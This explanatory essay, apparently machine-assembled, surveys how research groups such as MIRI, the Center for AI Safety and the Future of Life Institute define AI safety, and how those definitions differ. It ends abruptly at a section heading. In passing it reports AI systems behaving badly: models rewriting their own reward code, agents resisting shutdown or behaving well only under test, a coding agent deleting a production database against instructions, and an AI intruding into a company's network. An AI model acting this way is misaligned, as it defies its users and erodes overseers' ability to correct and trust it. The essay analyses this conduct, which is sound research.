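# How research organisations define AI safety and what they include in it

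## Where the phrase "AI safety" came from and where definitions are found

AI safety is a field of research and policy concerned with harm from artificial intelligence. Universities, nonprofits, AI companies and governments use the phrase to mean different things. Some mean preventing humanity from losing control of very capable AI systems. Others include any catastrophe in which AI plays a large part, and still others include any harm from AI, such as a hiring tool's bias. The definition helps determine which research gets money, which harms a company tests for before releasing a model, and whom governments treat as experts.

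Two nonprofits in California differ widely in the range of risks they cover. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley describes its work as research and outreach to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. It wants AI development to stop until someone has worked out how to give such a system the right goals. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco includes that risk under the label "rogue AIs", but also lists malicious use, such as engineered pandemics; races between companies or between states; and accidents inside the organisations that build AI. It counts autonomous weapons, AI-enabled cyberwarfare and "flash wars" among the risks of races. In a flash war, automated systems behave unexpectedly and a clash escalates within moments, much as prices collapsed in the 2010 stock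 market flash crash.

The center's account of AI safety includes preventing a war that starts because two countries' automated defences misread each other. This work falls outside MIRI's mission because such a war could start without superintelligence.

### From "friendly AI" to "AI safety"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax filings from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) summarises Yudkowsky's idea of a Friendly AI as one that on the whole acts to humanity's benefit and is generally benevolent. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within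 about three years that getting a machine to hold human values was a hard problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013.

The word "safety" came into use in several ways. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, spoke of "AI safety engineering" at a conference in 2011. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the book brought the worry about uncontrollable machines to a large audience. In January 2015 a new nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico for a meeting called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The institute's page about the event, dated that October, is instead titled *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

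The meeting produced an open letter, and coverage of it shows that at the start of 2015 an "AI safety researcher" was typically someone who wrote about superintelligence. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, divided the signatories into "AI scientists" and "AI safety researchers". The three it named as safety researchers were Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants days later, explaining that "AI safety is important".

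### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) gave the phrase a much more ordinary meaning. The paper defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design AI systems badly. It mentions in passing that people often use "AI safety" in public discussion to mean reducing the risk of such accidents. The definition sets no minimum size for the harm.

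"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates five problems with a robot that cleans an office. The robot may knock over a vase because the direct route is faster (a negative side effect). If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision (reward hacking, where a system satisfies the letter of its objective but not the purpose). It should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray phones, though it cannot ask a person about every object (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). It should also cope with being moved from the office to a factory floor, where behaviour it learned in the office may be dangerous (distributional shift). Amodei and colleagues grouped the problems by cause. In the first two, the designers wrote down the wrong objective. In the third, they had the right objective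 but checking it often was impractical. The last two can arise even with a correct objective, if the system learns from too little data or poor data, or if the model is not expressive enough.

The six researchers said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they deliberately excluded it as a different class of problem. They also chose not to argue from superintelligence, on the ground that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They were not denying the larger danger, since they expected the same problems to matter more as AI grew more capable. The resulting definition covers harm of any severity, but only from a narrow set of causes. It includes a vase broken by accident, but not fraud committed with a chatbot that works exactly as designed.

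*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 problems to real cases and looks for aspects of each case that the original scheme does not adequately address. The scheme classifies problems only by where in the technical design process things went wrong, so it largely leaves out the pressures on the designers, which turn out to matter a good deal.

### Bletchley and the first state institutes

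Most newspaper readers met the phrase only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Brigitte Nerlich plotted its appearances in a news database for Making Science Public's *AI safety* (2024) and found that English-language coverage exploded shortly afterwards. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up an AI Safety Institute; the United States announced an institute of its own the same month and launched it in February 2024. Nerlich, who says plainly that she is no AI expert, tried to find out what all these people were talking about. She came away thinking that the definition was breaking down, and noted a worry among some commentators that it would soon stretch from nuclear weapons to workforce skills. (The British institute has since replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".)

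### Krueger's account of the drift

David Krueger, an AI researcher who was a founding research director at the British institute, argues in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026) that the community working on existential risk took up the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concern respectable. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Krueger, who belongs to this community, says it broadened the subject to include things like "making self-driving cars not crash", and he gives "Concrete Problems" as an example.

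Krueger says the plan worked but also diluted the term "AI safety". When he arrived at the institute, his fellow research director Yarin Gal described his own field as "AI safety" rather than "AI existential safety", a term others had popularised to counter the dilution.

"Alignment" served the same purpose. It referred to the technical problem of giving an AI system the right goals, while misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Contributors to a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, trace theword to a 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They say Yudkowsky used it in 2015 and that it became widespread from 2018, when a newsletter and a research forum put it in their names. One contributor says people preferred "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to cover other ethical and security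 concerns, and they wanted a word for the existential ones. A teacher in the same discussion disagrees and still uses "AI safety" with undergraduates because outsiders understand it.

The meaning of "alignment" then changed too. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could translate or answer questions only if the user prompted it cleverly, because its training had taught it only to continue text. Alignment techniques turned such models into products that follow instructions. In his second post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger says that AI researchers then began using "alignment" to mean little more than getting language models to do what people want. A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. "AI safety", meanwhile, is again shorthand for existential safety, although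 it still covers a larger set of concerns.

Krueger's account is one participant's reading, and some parts are better supported than others. The narrowing is well documented. Besides the LessWrong discussion, a researcher who prefers "alignment" to "safety" already complains in the essay *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* that the meaning of the newer word is shifting. The date of the broadening is also fairly well supported. *What just happened?*, a critical essay by another participant, also treats "Concrete Problems" as an early step in a turn towards pragmatic, empirical work. If anything, Krueger merges two events, since the coverage of January 2015 attached "AI safety" to people who feared superintelligence, and the broad meaning appears clearly only in 2016.

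The motive is harder to establish. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper, complained that most earlier debate had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and called for grounding it in real machine learning research. That is consistent with wanting to win over sceptical colleagues, but also with thinking that problems open to experiment were better problems. The 2016 texts do not show that legitimacy was the plan, though it may well have been a welcome effect.

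### Where a definition can be found

Because the phrase is so unsettled, documents in which organisations commit themselves are a better guide to its meaning than a dictionary. Five kinds matter most. A mission statement gives the purpose in a sentence or two, usually for the public and donors. A research agenda such as "Concrete Problems" lists the questions its writers think worth answering, though they may leave out topics they consider important. A grant call has more force, since it specifies which projects a funder will pay for. In risk policies, AI companies name the harms they will test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Finally, anyone measuring the size of the field needs a rule for counting papers, and that rule is also a definition, even if its writer thinks of it as a search filter.

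These documents can be inconsistent even within a single organisation. The Center for AI Safety's page *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* states its mission in the title, but the research listed there includes a benchmark of how much remote work AI can automate and a 2026 paper on measuring the "functional pleasure and pain" of AI systems. Automation at scale is plausibly a societal risk. The wellbeing of AI systems is harder to count as one, so either the mission is broader than it sounds or the center publishes work outside it.

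In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between manifest and operative concepts. A group's manifest concept is the one its members believe they are applying when they use a word, and its operative concept is the one that determines how they apply it in particular cases. For an organisation, these are its stated definition and the working definition that its choices about hiring, funding and publishing reveal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini believe that many safety researchers would agree, if asked, that their field aims to reduce harms from AI in general, even though they often treat research on bias or privacy as marginal to it.

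Even stated definitions need close reading. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite "Concrete Problems" and a definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, as evidence that something like the general definition is found everywhere. But "Concrete Problems" covers only accidents, and the Georgetown definition refers to "unintended behavior in machine learning systems". Read literally, both leave out deliberate crime, which a definition covering all harms would have to include.

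### Three questions that separate the definitions

Most disagreements about the scope of AI safety are about how severe the harm must be, what causes it, and how directly the AI must cause it.

The definitions differ most visibly in how severe a harm must be to count. The minimum is extinction in MIRI's mission, a risk to a whole society in the Center for AI Safety's, and an accident as minor as a broken vase in "Concrete Problems".

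The standard division of AI risks by cause comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time mainly discussed accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises from how AI changes the incentives and relations among people, firms or states, without any one faulty system or malicious user. They compare this to the European railways of 1914, which ran as intended. On one prominent interpretation, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause the First World War.

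The causes overlap in real cases. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. At the time, they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close the project. Better engineers or different incentives might have helped, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe want regulators to look at the incentives.

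The question people most often fail to ask about a definition of AI safety is how directly AI must contribute to a harm. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing that it could still strike back after an attack. If AI made it easy to track submarines and mobile missiles, a government might doubt that its weapons would survive, and in a crisis it might escalate first. The war itself could involve no AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI would still have raised the risk of war, though they concede that it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is. Whether work to prevent such a war counts as AI safety depends on how indirect a contribution the definition allows.

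Five definitions recur among the organisations that use the phrase or deal with the same risks. They answer the three questions roughly as follows.

| Definition | How severe? | What cause? | How directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control definition | Humanity loses control of advanced AI, above all permanently | Chiefly misalignment | AI systems themselves escape control |
| Catastrophe definition | Any very large harm | Any, including misuse, war and accidents | AI plays a main part |
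| All-harms definition | Any harm, large or small, present or future | Any | The harm comes from AI's development or use |
| Engineering definition | Any unacceptable risk to people, property or the environment | Chiefly failures in the system's intended setting | The system itself poses the risk |
| Security definition | Threats to national security, and crime | Chiefly misuse | AI serves as a tool for weapons, cyber attacks or fraud |

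## Safety as keeping humanity in control of AI

Under the loss-of-control definition, AI safety is work to keep humanity from losing control of advanced AI, especially where the loss could be permanent. Some of the definition's strongest supporters, including MIRI, are now campaigners. From 2013 to 2018, MIRI worked on mathematical problems relevant to alignment. It no longer expects anyone to solve alignment before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI, and it regards human extinction as the default outcome if they build it. In 2025, its governance team set out a research programme towards an "Off Switch" and drafted a treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence too early.

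ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, has the same aim. Andrea Miotti (2026) writes in *ControlAI 2025 impact report* that its mission is to "avert the extinction risks posed by superintelligence". The group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, defines superintelligent AI as a system more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The group argues that governments should prohibit it because no method exists to control it. ControlAI's *About Us* begins with the broader "risks to humanity from artificial intelligence" but soon narrows to extinction.

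Neither mission statement contains the phrase "AI safety", so readers have to infer the definition from the two groups' work. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to align powerful AI with human values, comes closer to using the phrase this way. The forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* says the site exists mainly because misaligned AI may be "the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". Its wiki lists "AI Safety" beside "superintelligence" and "Friendly AI" as a common term in the same area.

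*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the AI safety problem as ensuring that AI systems reliably act in ways that are not harmful or dangerous, "including (but not limited to)" systems more intelligent than humans. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the paper as defining "the AI safety problem" as a threat to human survival or a risk of permanent disempowerment, but the sentence they quote comes earlier in the same passage and only reports what a number of prominent experts have argued. Dalrymple and colleagues share MIRI's fear of these outcomes, but their definition of the problem is much wider.

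Some researchers use one term for AI safety in general and another for work on extinction-level risks. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) uses "AI safety" to mean getting AI systems to avoid risks in general, and "AI existential safety" for the extreme special case concerned with risks at least as bad, morally, as human extinction. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also uses "AI existential safety" and has written down what it includes.

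### The Future of Life Institute's definition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) needed a precise definition of AI existential safety research because it pays people to do it. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* covers two kinds of work: analysis of the risk and technical research to reduce it. FLI's Vitalik Buterin fellowship funds five years of a PhD in AI existential safety, with a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. FLI took no applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsidered the programme.

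The analysis must address the "most probable ways" in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and which research could make one less likely. A future in which people survived but never again governed themselves could count as such a catastrophe. A researcher might list technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce the risk, or specify properties of AI systems that raise or lower that risk and ways to measure them. A researcher could also argue that an existing list of problems is misguided.

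FLI counts technical research if its success could help bring the risk down to "extremely low levels". Its examples include giving AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving human overseers or amassing resources, and developing mathematical descriptions of advanced systems. They also include research on cyber threats to the integrity of advanced AI, although a human criminal may be behind a cyber attack. FLI's definition sets a strict threshold for severity but places few limits on cause. Most of the examples concern AI that escapes control, but the wording does not exclude an extinction that a person caused with AI's help.

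FLI gives examples of research that does not automatically count. One is preventing smaller disasters, such as collisions between self-driving cars, or racial discrimination by software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Another is making AI more competent in general, for instance by improving generative models. Either can qualify as part of "a coherent plan" for generalising the work and applying it to minimise existential risk. FLI says in *Technical PhD Fellowships* that preventing smaller disasters is valuable but outside the fellowship's scope.

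Whether research counts as AI safety under FLI's definition can therefore depend on its purpose. FLI includes interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a model produce its answers, "to the extent that" it helps people judge whether a system's behaviour in new situations could cause an existential catastrophe. Suppose a paper finds a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a language model gives an answer it has the information to recognise as false. The paper would not automatically count if the researchers only wanted to stop a shop's chatbot from misquoting prices. A paper with identical results would count if the researchers were working towards catching deception in far more capable models and planned to check whether the pattern could still be used to detect false answers in situations unlike the training data.

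One weakness of a test of purpose is that applicants can add a paragraph about extinction to work they already planned to do. Someone at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has to decide whether the plan is coherent. FLI's list of the fellowship's results includes papers on the political biases of language models and on how content moderation differs between countries. These subjects seem closer to the discrimination example than to extinction. The papers may belong to a larger plan, or FLI may list whatever its grantees later published. It is unclear from the titles whether FLI uses a looser definition in practice than the one it states.

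FLI also requires its fellows to agree to give half their gross pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join any company that is racing to build human-level or superhuman AI without pushing for strong, binding regulation. This applies even if they join to work on safety, because FLI considers such a move a net negative for humanity whatever the role.

The Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* uses the unqualified term "AI safety research" more broadly, for work in many disciplines from economics and law to security. This fits the institute's position on AI, which covers more dangers than loss of control. The word "existential" narrows the fellowship's definition.

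### The case for a separate field

The argument for making this work a field of its own is that humanity might be unable to reverse a loss of control, that an AI agent resisting correction poses a different technical problem from a faulty product, that few other people work on the problem, and that a field needs a focus.

Irreversibility matters because engineers have usually been able to keep building while they worked out why things failed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. People could not improve AI in the same way after an accident that left them extinct or permanently powerless.

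That seems right, but it doesn't show how likely such an accident is. Irreversible harm also isn't unique to AI that escapes control. If a terrorist used an obedient AI system to engineer a pandemic that killed everyone, the result would be just as permanent. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to set a high bar for severity, as FLI does, but not a good reason to leave out misuse.

Loss of control differs from other safety problems in that the system may resist correction. A car with bad brakes does not hide the fault from the mechanic, but an AI agent with a goal may have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve much once it is off. Almost any goal would give it that reason, as well as a reason to gather resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Dalrymple and colleagues add that designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and that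 a system may not adopt even a well-specified goal in the way they intended. Testing may not reveal the problem, since a system could recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could lead an AI system to seek power and escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the eight properties. They called autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself elsewhere and keeps itself running, "speculative" because the two studies of it disagreed. The evidence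 leaned against situational awareness, a system's ability to understand and use facts about itself and its circumstances.

These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not estimates of probability. A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues shows why the reviewers went no higher than "weakly". They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that computed their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining nor training in harmlessness eliminated it entirely. The result is quite alarming as a demonstration that such behaviour is possible, but it is much less informative about whether it will occur in practice, because developers may never train a model on such a sequence by accident.

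The review's two lead authors work at FLI, and they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. But the studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since then, so the mixed verdict on replication in particular may be out of date.

This gives fairly good support to the idea that resistance is a distinct problem, at least for testing, but less support to the idea that resistance needs separate methods. Dalrymple and colleagues think present harms and threats to survival raise similar technical challenges, and propose one family of solutions for both. A developer would write a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, build a model of how the AI system affects the world, and use a verifier to prove that the system meets the specification according to that model. If this worked, it could apply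 to a system that controls a medical device as well as to a superintelligence.

The claim that few others work on the problem is harder to defend now than it was ten years ago. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks and requires assessment of it. Systemic risks here are those that have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report. The safety policies of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI also address it, under that name or a similar one. ControlAI says most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence, but it has briefed more than 400 of them, and over 125 in Britain support its campaign.

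Research has not kept pace with this attention. Uuk and colleagues describe the empirical literature as small and dominated by preprints and reports. Neglect therefore remains a decent reason to fund the work, but it has little bearing on what "AI safety" should mean, since a neglected problem can be just one part of a field.

The argument about focus has more to do with the field's boundaries. The Alignment Forum's founders wanted a place where people with a shared technical background could discuss a subject whose methods were not yet settled. They made membership so selective that some professional alignment researchers do not qualify. This lets members discuss hard questions without first explaining the basics.

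Defining safety as keeping humanity in control of AI can also lead researchers to overlook relevant work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text. Someone who studies only the bomb-making instructions might overlook what others have learned from studying hate speech. They expect researchers with wider social and technical expertise to have useful ideas about catastrophic risks too, and they oppose a separate discipline under any name.

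Their examples show why specialists should talk to people in neighbouring fields, but I don't think they show that there should be no specialists. Critch's terminology allows for both specialists and conversation between fields.

### Research on today's models

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object that the narrow definition does not fit the work that safety researchers do. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers try to make models withstand inputs designed to make them fail, train them on human preferences, or examine their internal workings. The two philosophers argue that this work has no deep connection with extinction and applies just as well to ordinary harms. A definition based on future catastrophe would therefore arbitrarily exclude much of what everyone already calls AI safety.

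A defender can reply with FLI's test of purpose. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, so researchers use present models as stand-ins, much as toxicologists use mice. They design some experiments to imitate the problem of supervising a superintelligence. In "sandwiching", researchers pick a task at which a model is better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert checks the result. Researchers want to find methods that would still work when no human expert could check the result.

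Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the reply. They say it depends on an extra premise, unrelated to what a given experiment found, that lessons from present systems will carry over to later ones, which may have a quite different design. They call this gatekeeping, because when two teams have similar results, only the one that talks about future systems gets into the field, and most people who talk that way already believe in the narrow definition.

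The complaint is strong against a journal or conference, where a result should have the same value whoever reports it. It is weaker against a funder like FLI, which is paying for five years of future work and has good reason to ask where that work is heading. The extra premise is harder to defend. Uuk and colleagues found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real-world use. For the most dangerous abilities, such a study may never exist, because no responsible researcher would let a system really try to escape. People who hold the loss-of-control definition therefore have to accept that some of the research they count as safety work may prove useless for its purpose.

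### What counts as losing control

The definition also depends on the term "loss of control", which people use very loosely. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date". Read literally, it covers a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails.

Official definitions differ on how severe a loss of control must be. The EU's Code of Practice refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A coding agent that ignores an instruction could meet the EU's definition, but it would not meet the report's if its user could regain control by closing the program.

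Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, distinguishes degrees of loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sorted those 12 by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

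The mildest degree, Deviation, covers events that do some harm but are easy to contain. In one case, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and stopping it is difficult and may be very expensive. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, so hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the main example is human extinction.

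Stix and colleagues set the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation. The researchers conclude from this that the term "loss of control" should not cover today's failures.

The distinction is useful, but the numbers behind it are shaky. The researchers used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot separate a terrible but brief event from a milder one that nobody can stop. The least costly scenario would cost about $30 billion, some twenty times the threshold, so the scenarios do not show where the threshold should be. People who write scenarios about AI also presumably prefer dramatic ones, so the absence of small failures from their work is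 weak evidence about what the term means.

A bigger gap concerns people who survive but no longer run their own affairs. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that an irreversible loss of control might leave humanity marginalised indefinitely rather than extinct. That outcome could count as an existential catastrophe under FLI's definition, but it has no clear place among Apollo's worked examples.

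Humanity might also lose control without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies could hand over more and more decisions, because they trusted the systems or feared falling behind competitors, until nobody understood enough to take the decisions back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this passive loss of control, but Uuk and colleagues leave it out of their review. The choice affects whose work counts as AI safety, since detecting deception in a model helps against a rebellion but does little to stop a government from willingly giving its powers away.

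Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most writers never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If AI disrupted the food supply, people who could no longer reliably feed themselves would have lost some control over their lives, even if every AI system involved were easy to switch off. The idea is sensible, but it would greatly broaden the loss-of-control definition, since most serious harms stop somebody from achieving a goal.

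Apollo's degrees define the term more narrowly but still overlap heavily with other dangers. The Bounded scenarios include engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure. Someone who wants to prevent a pandemic may not care whether an AI system started it by malfunctioning or a terrorist started it with an AI system's help. MIRI and ControlAI are mainly concerned with the Strict degree.

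## Safety as preventing any AI catastrophe, including war and cyber attack

Under the catastrophe definition, AI safety is work to prevent any very large harm in which AI plays a main part. A war counts if automated systems did much to start it, even if humans controlled those systems throughout.

The Center for AI Safety sets out this view in detail in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). The paper describes catastrophes as events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so the line between a catastrophe and an ordinary disaster is a matter of judgement. Its four categories of risk, sorted by cause, define the scope more clearly.

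| Source of risk | Kind of cause | Example | One proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to design a deadlier virus | Restrict access to models with dangerous biological abilities |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Rival states hand military decisions to AI to keep up with each other | International agreements that each side can verify |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | A thief steals a dangerous model from a careless developer | Outside audits and several layers of defence |
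| Rogue AIs | Internal to the AI system | An AI agent seeks power to achieve a goal nobody intended | Research on detecting deception and hidden abilities |

Malicious use requires no fault in the AI system. In 2022, researchers took a system built to design non-toxic drugs and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. These were only designs, but the system did exactly what its users asked. Organisational accidents can happen without a malicious user or an AI race. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) mentions OpenAI researchers who accidentally modified a language model to produce "maximally bad output".

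Only the last row of the table concerns AI that escapes control. Hendrycks and colleagues think this problem needs a greater share of technical effort than the others, which laws and better management can also reduce. They include the other problems partly because one cause can make another worse. For example, a company in a race might spend less on information security, and thieves could then steal a model and use it in an attack. A research team in a hurry might mistake gains in capability for gains in safety, which would leave less time to learn how to control AI.

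This argument gives people who care only about extinction a reason to work on smaller dangers. But almost anything that affects competition between companies or countries affects AI somehow, including trade policy and the price of electricity, so someone still has to judge which connections are strong enough to matter.

### How war and cyber conflict enter

The Center for AI Safety discusses war mostly as part of the AI race. Its researchers worry that autonomous weapons, which find and kill targets without human intervention, could make governments more willing to fight, though they do not regard the weapons as necessarily catastrophic in themselves. A government that can attack without risking its own soldiers faces less opposition at home, so it may attack more readily. Remote-controlled weapons already offer some of this advantage, but they need human operators and the enemy can jam their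 signals. Autonomous weapons could avoid both limits. The argument about domestic politics is plausible, but a leader who expects the enemy to bomb his cities in return still has a strong reason not to attack.

Cyber attacks on infrastructure could also lead to war. In 2015, a Russian military unit hacked into Ukraine's power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will make such attacks more common and help the attackers hide. A state that could not tell who had attacked it might retaliate against the wrong country. Similar confusion occurred on a small scale in 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face and the victims did not know who was responsible until OpenAI told them, according to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*.

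Automated retaliation would leave even less time to find out. A leak in 2014 revealed that America's National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyber attacks automatically. Some suggested that it might one day strike back without human involvement. If two states adopted automatic retaliation, a false alarm could start an exchange of attacks before anyone had checked it, leading to the "flash war" described earlier.

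The usual historical example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty near Moscow in September 1983 when the early warning system reported incoming American missiles. He judged the warning to be a false alarm, and it turned out to be a technical malfunction. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an AI system in charge could have started a nuclear war. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls an AI system's likely decision "anyone's guess". Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would almost certainly have been much larger. A programmer could have given a machine the same rule, but only by thinking of it beforehand. The story is therefore better evidence for keeping a person involved in the decision than for any prediction about what AI would do.

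Governments might automate their weapons even if they understood these risks. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who expect a 99% chance of losing a war if they do not automate, and a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI if they do. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation may take the 10% chance, although it also puts everyone else at risk. If their rivals reason the same way, both sides automate, neither gains much of an advantage, and the whole world is in more danger. The percentages are invented, but the reasoning explains why the center recommends international agreements and human oversight of nuclear launches in addition to research on controlling AI.

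### Using AI to make its surroundings safer

The catastrophe definition also brings in technical work that has nothing to do with fixing a faulty AI system. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, listed four problems for machine learning researchers. Three concern the AI system itself: making it withstand attacks and unusual events, monitoring it, and aligning it with human values. They called the fourth "systemic safety", by which they meant using machine learning to reduce dangers in the surroundings where AI operates. (The EU's Code of Practice uses "systemic risks" in a different sense.)

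One of those dangers is insecure software. An AI system that controls machinery runs alongside ordinary programs, and an attacker who finds a security flaw in one of those programs may be able to take over the AI system. Machine learning could also make cyber attacks easier to carry out and harder to detect. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to build systems that detect intruders, find flaws in code and eventually repair those flaws. In 2021 they called the severity of the threat speculative, but it has become much less so since AI models broke into real companies' networks during tests in 2026.

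They also asked researchers to choose techniques that are "clearly defensive". This is difficult because a tool that finds flaws for owners to repair also shows attackers where to break in. Tools that detect intruders are easier to keep defensive because attackers have little use for them.

The other danger is bad decisions by the people in charge. Nuclear weapons worked reliably during the Cold War, yet misunderstandings between governments brought the world close to disaster several times. The 2021 agenda proposes AI systems that forecast political and military events, and others that point out considerations leaders have missed. Researchers could test a forecasting system by giving it only information from before a major historical event and checking whether it predicts the event. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues call this whole approach speculative and warn that officials might rely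 on such tools too much.

Under this agenda, an engineer who uses machine learning to protect a power station from hackers is doing safety research. "Concrete Problems" praised work on security in 2016 but left it out. The later agenda defines safety more broadly than preventing catastrophe. Its definition covers machine learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are rare but extreme events.

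Other researchers have adopted the term "systemic safety" but dropped part of its original meaning. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses it mainly to mean running AI on trustworthy software in secure environments, and lists stabilising international relations as a separate problem. "Systemic safety" in a research agenda therefore doesn't always include preventing wars.

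### The Future of Life Institute's longer list

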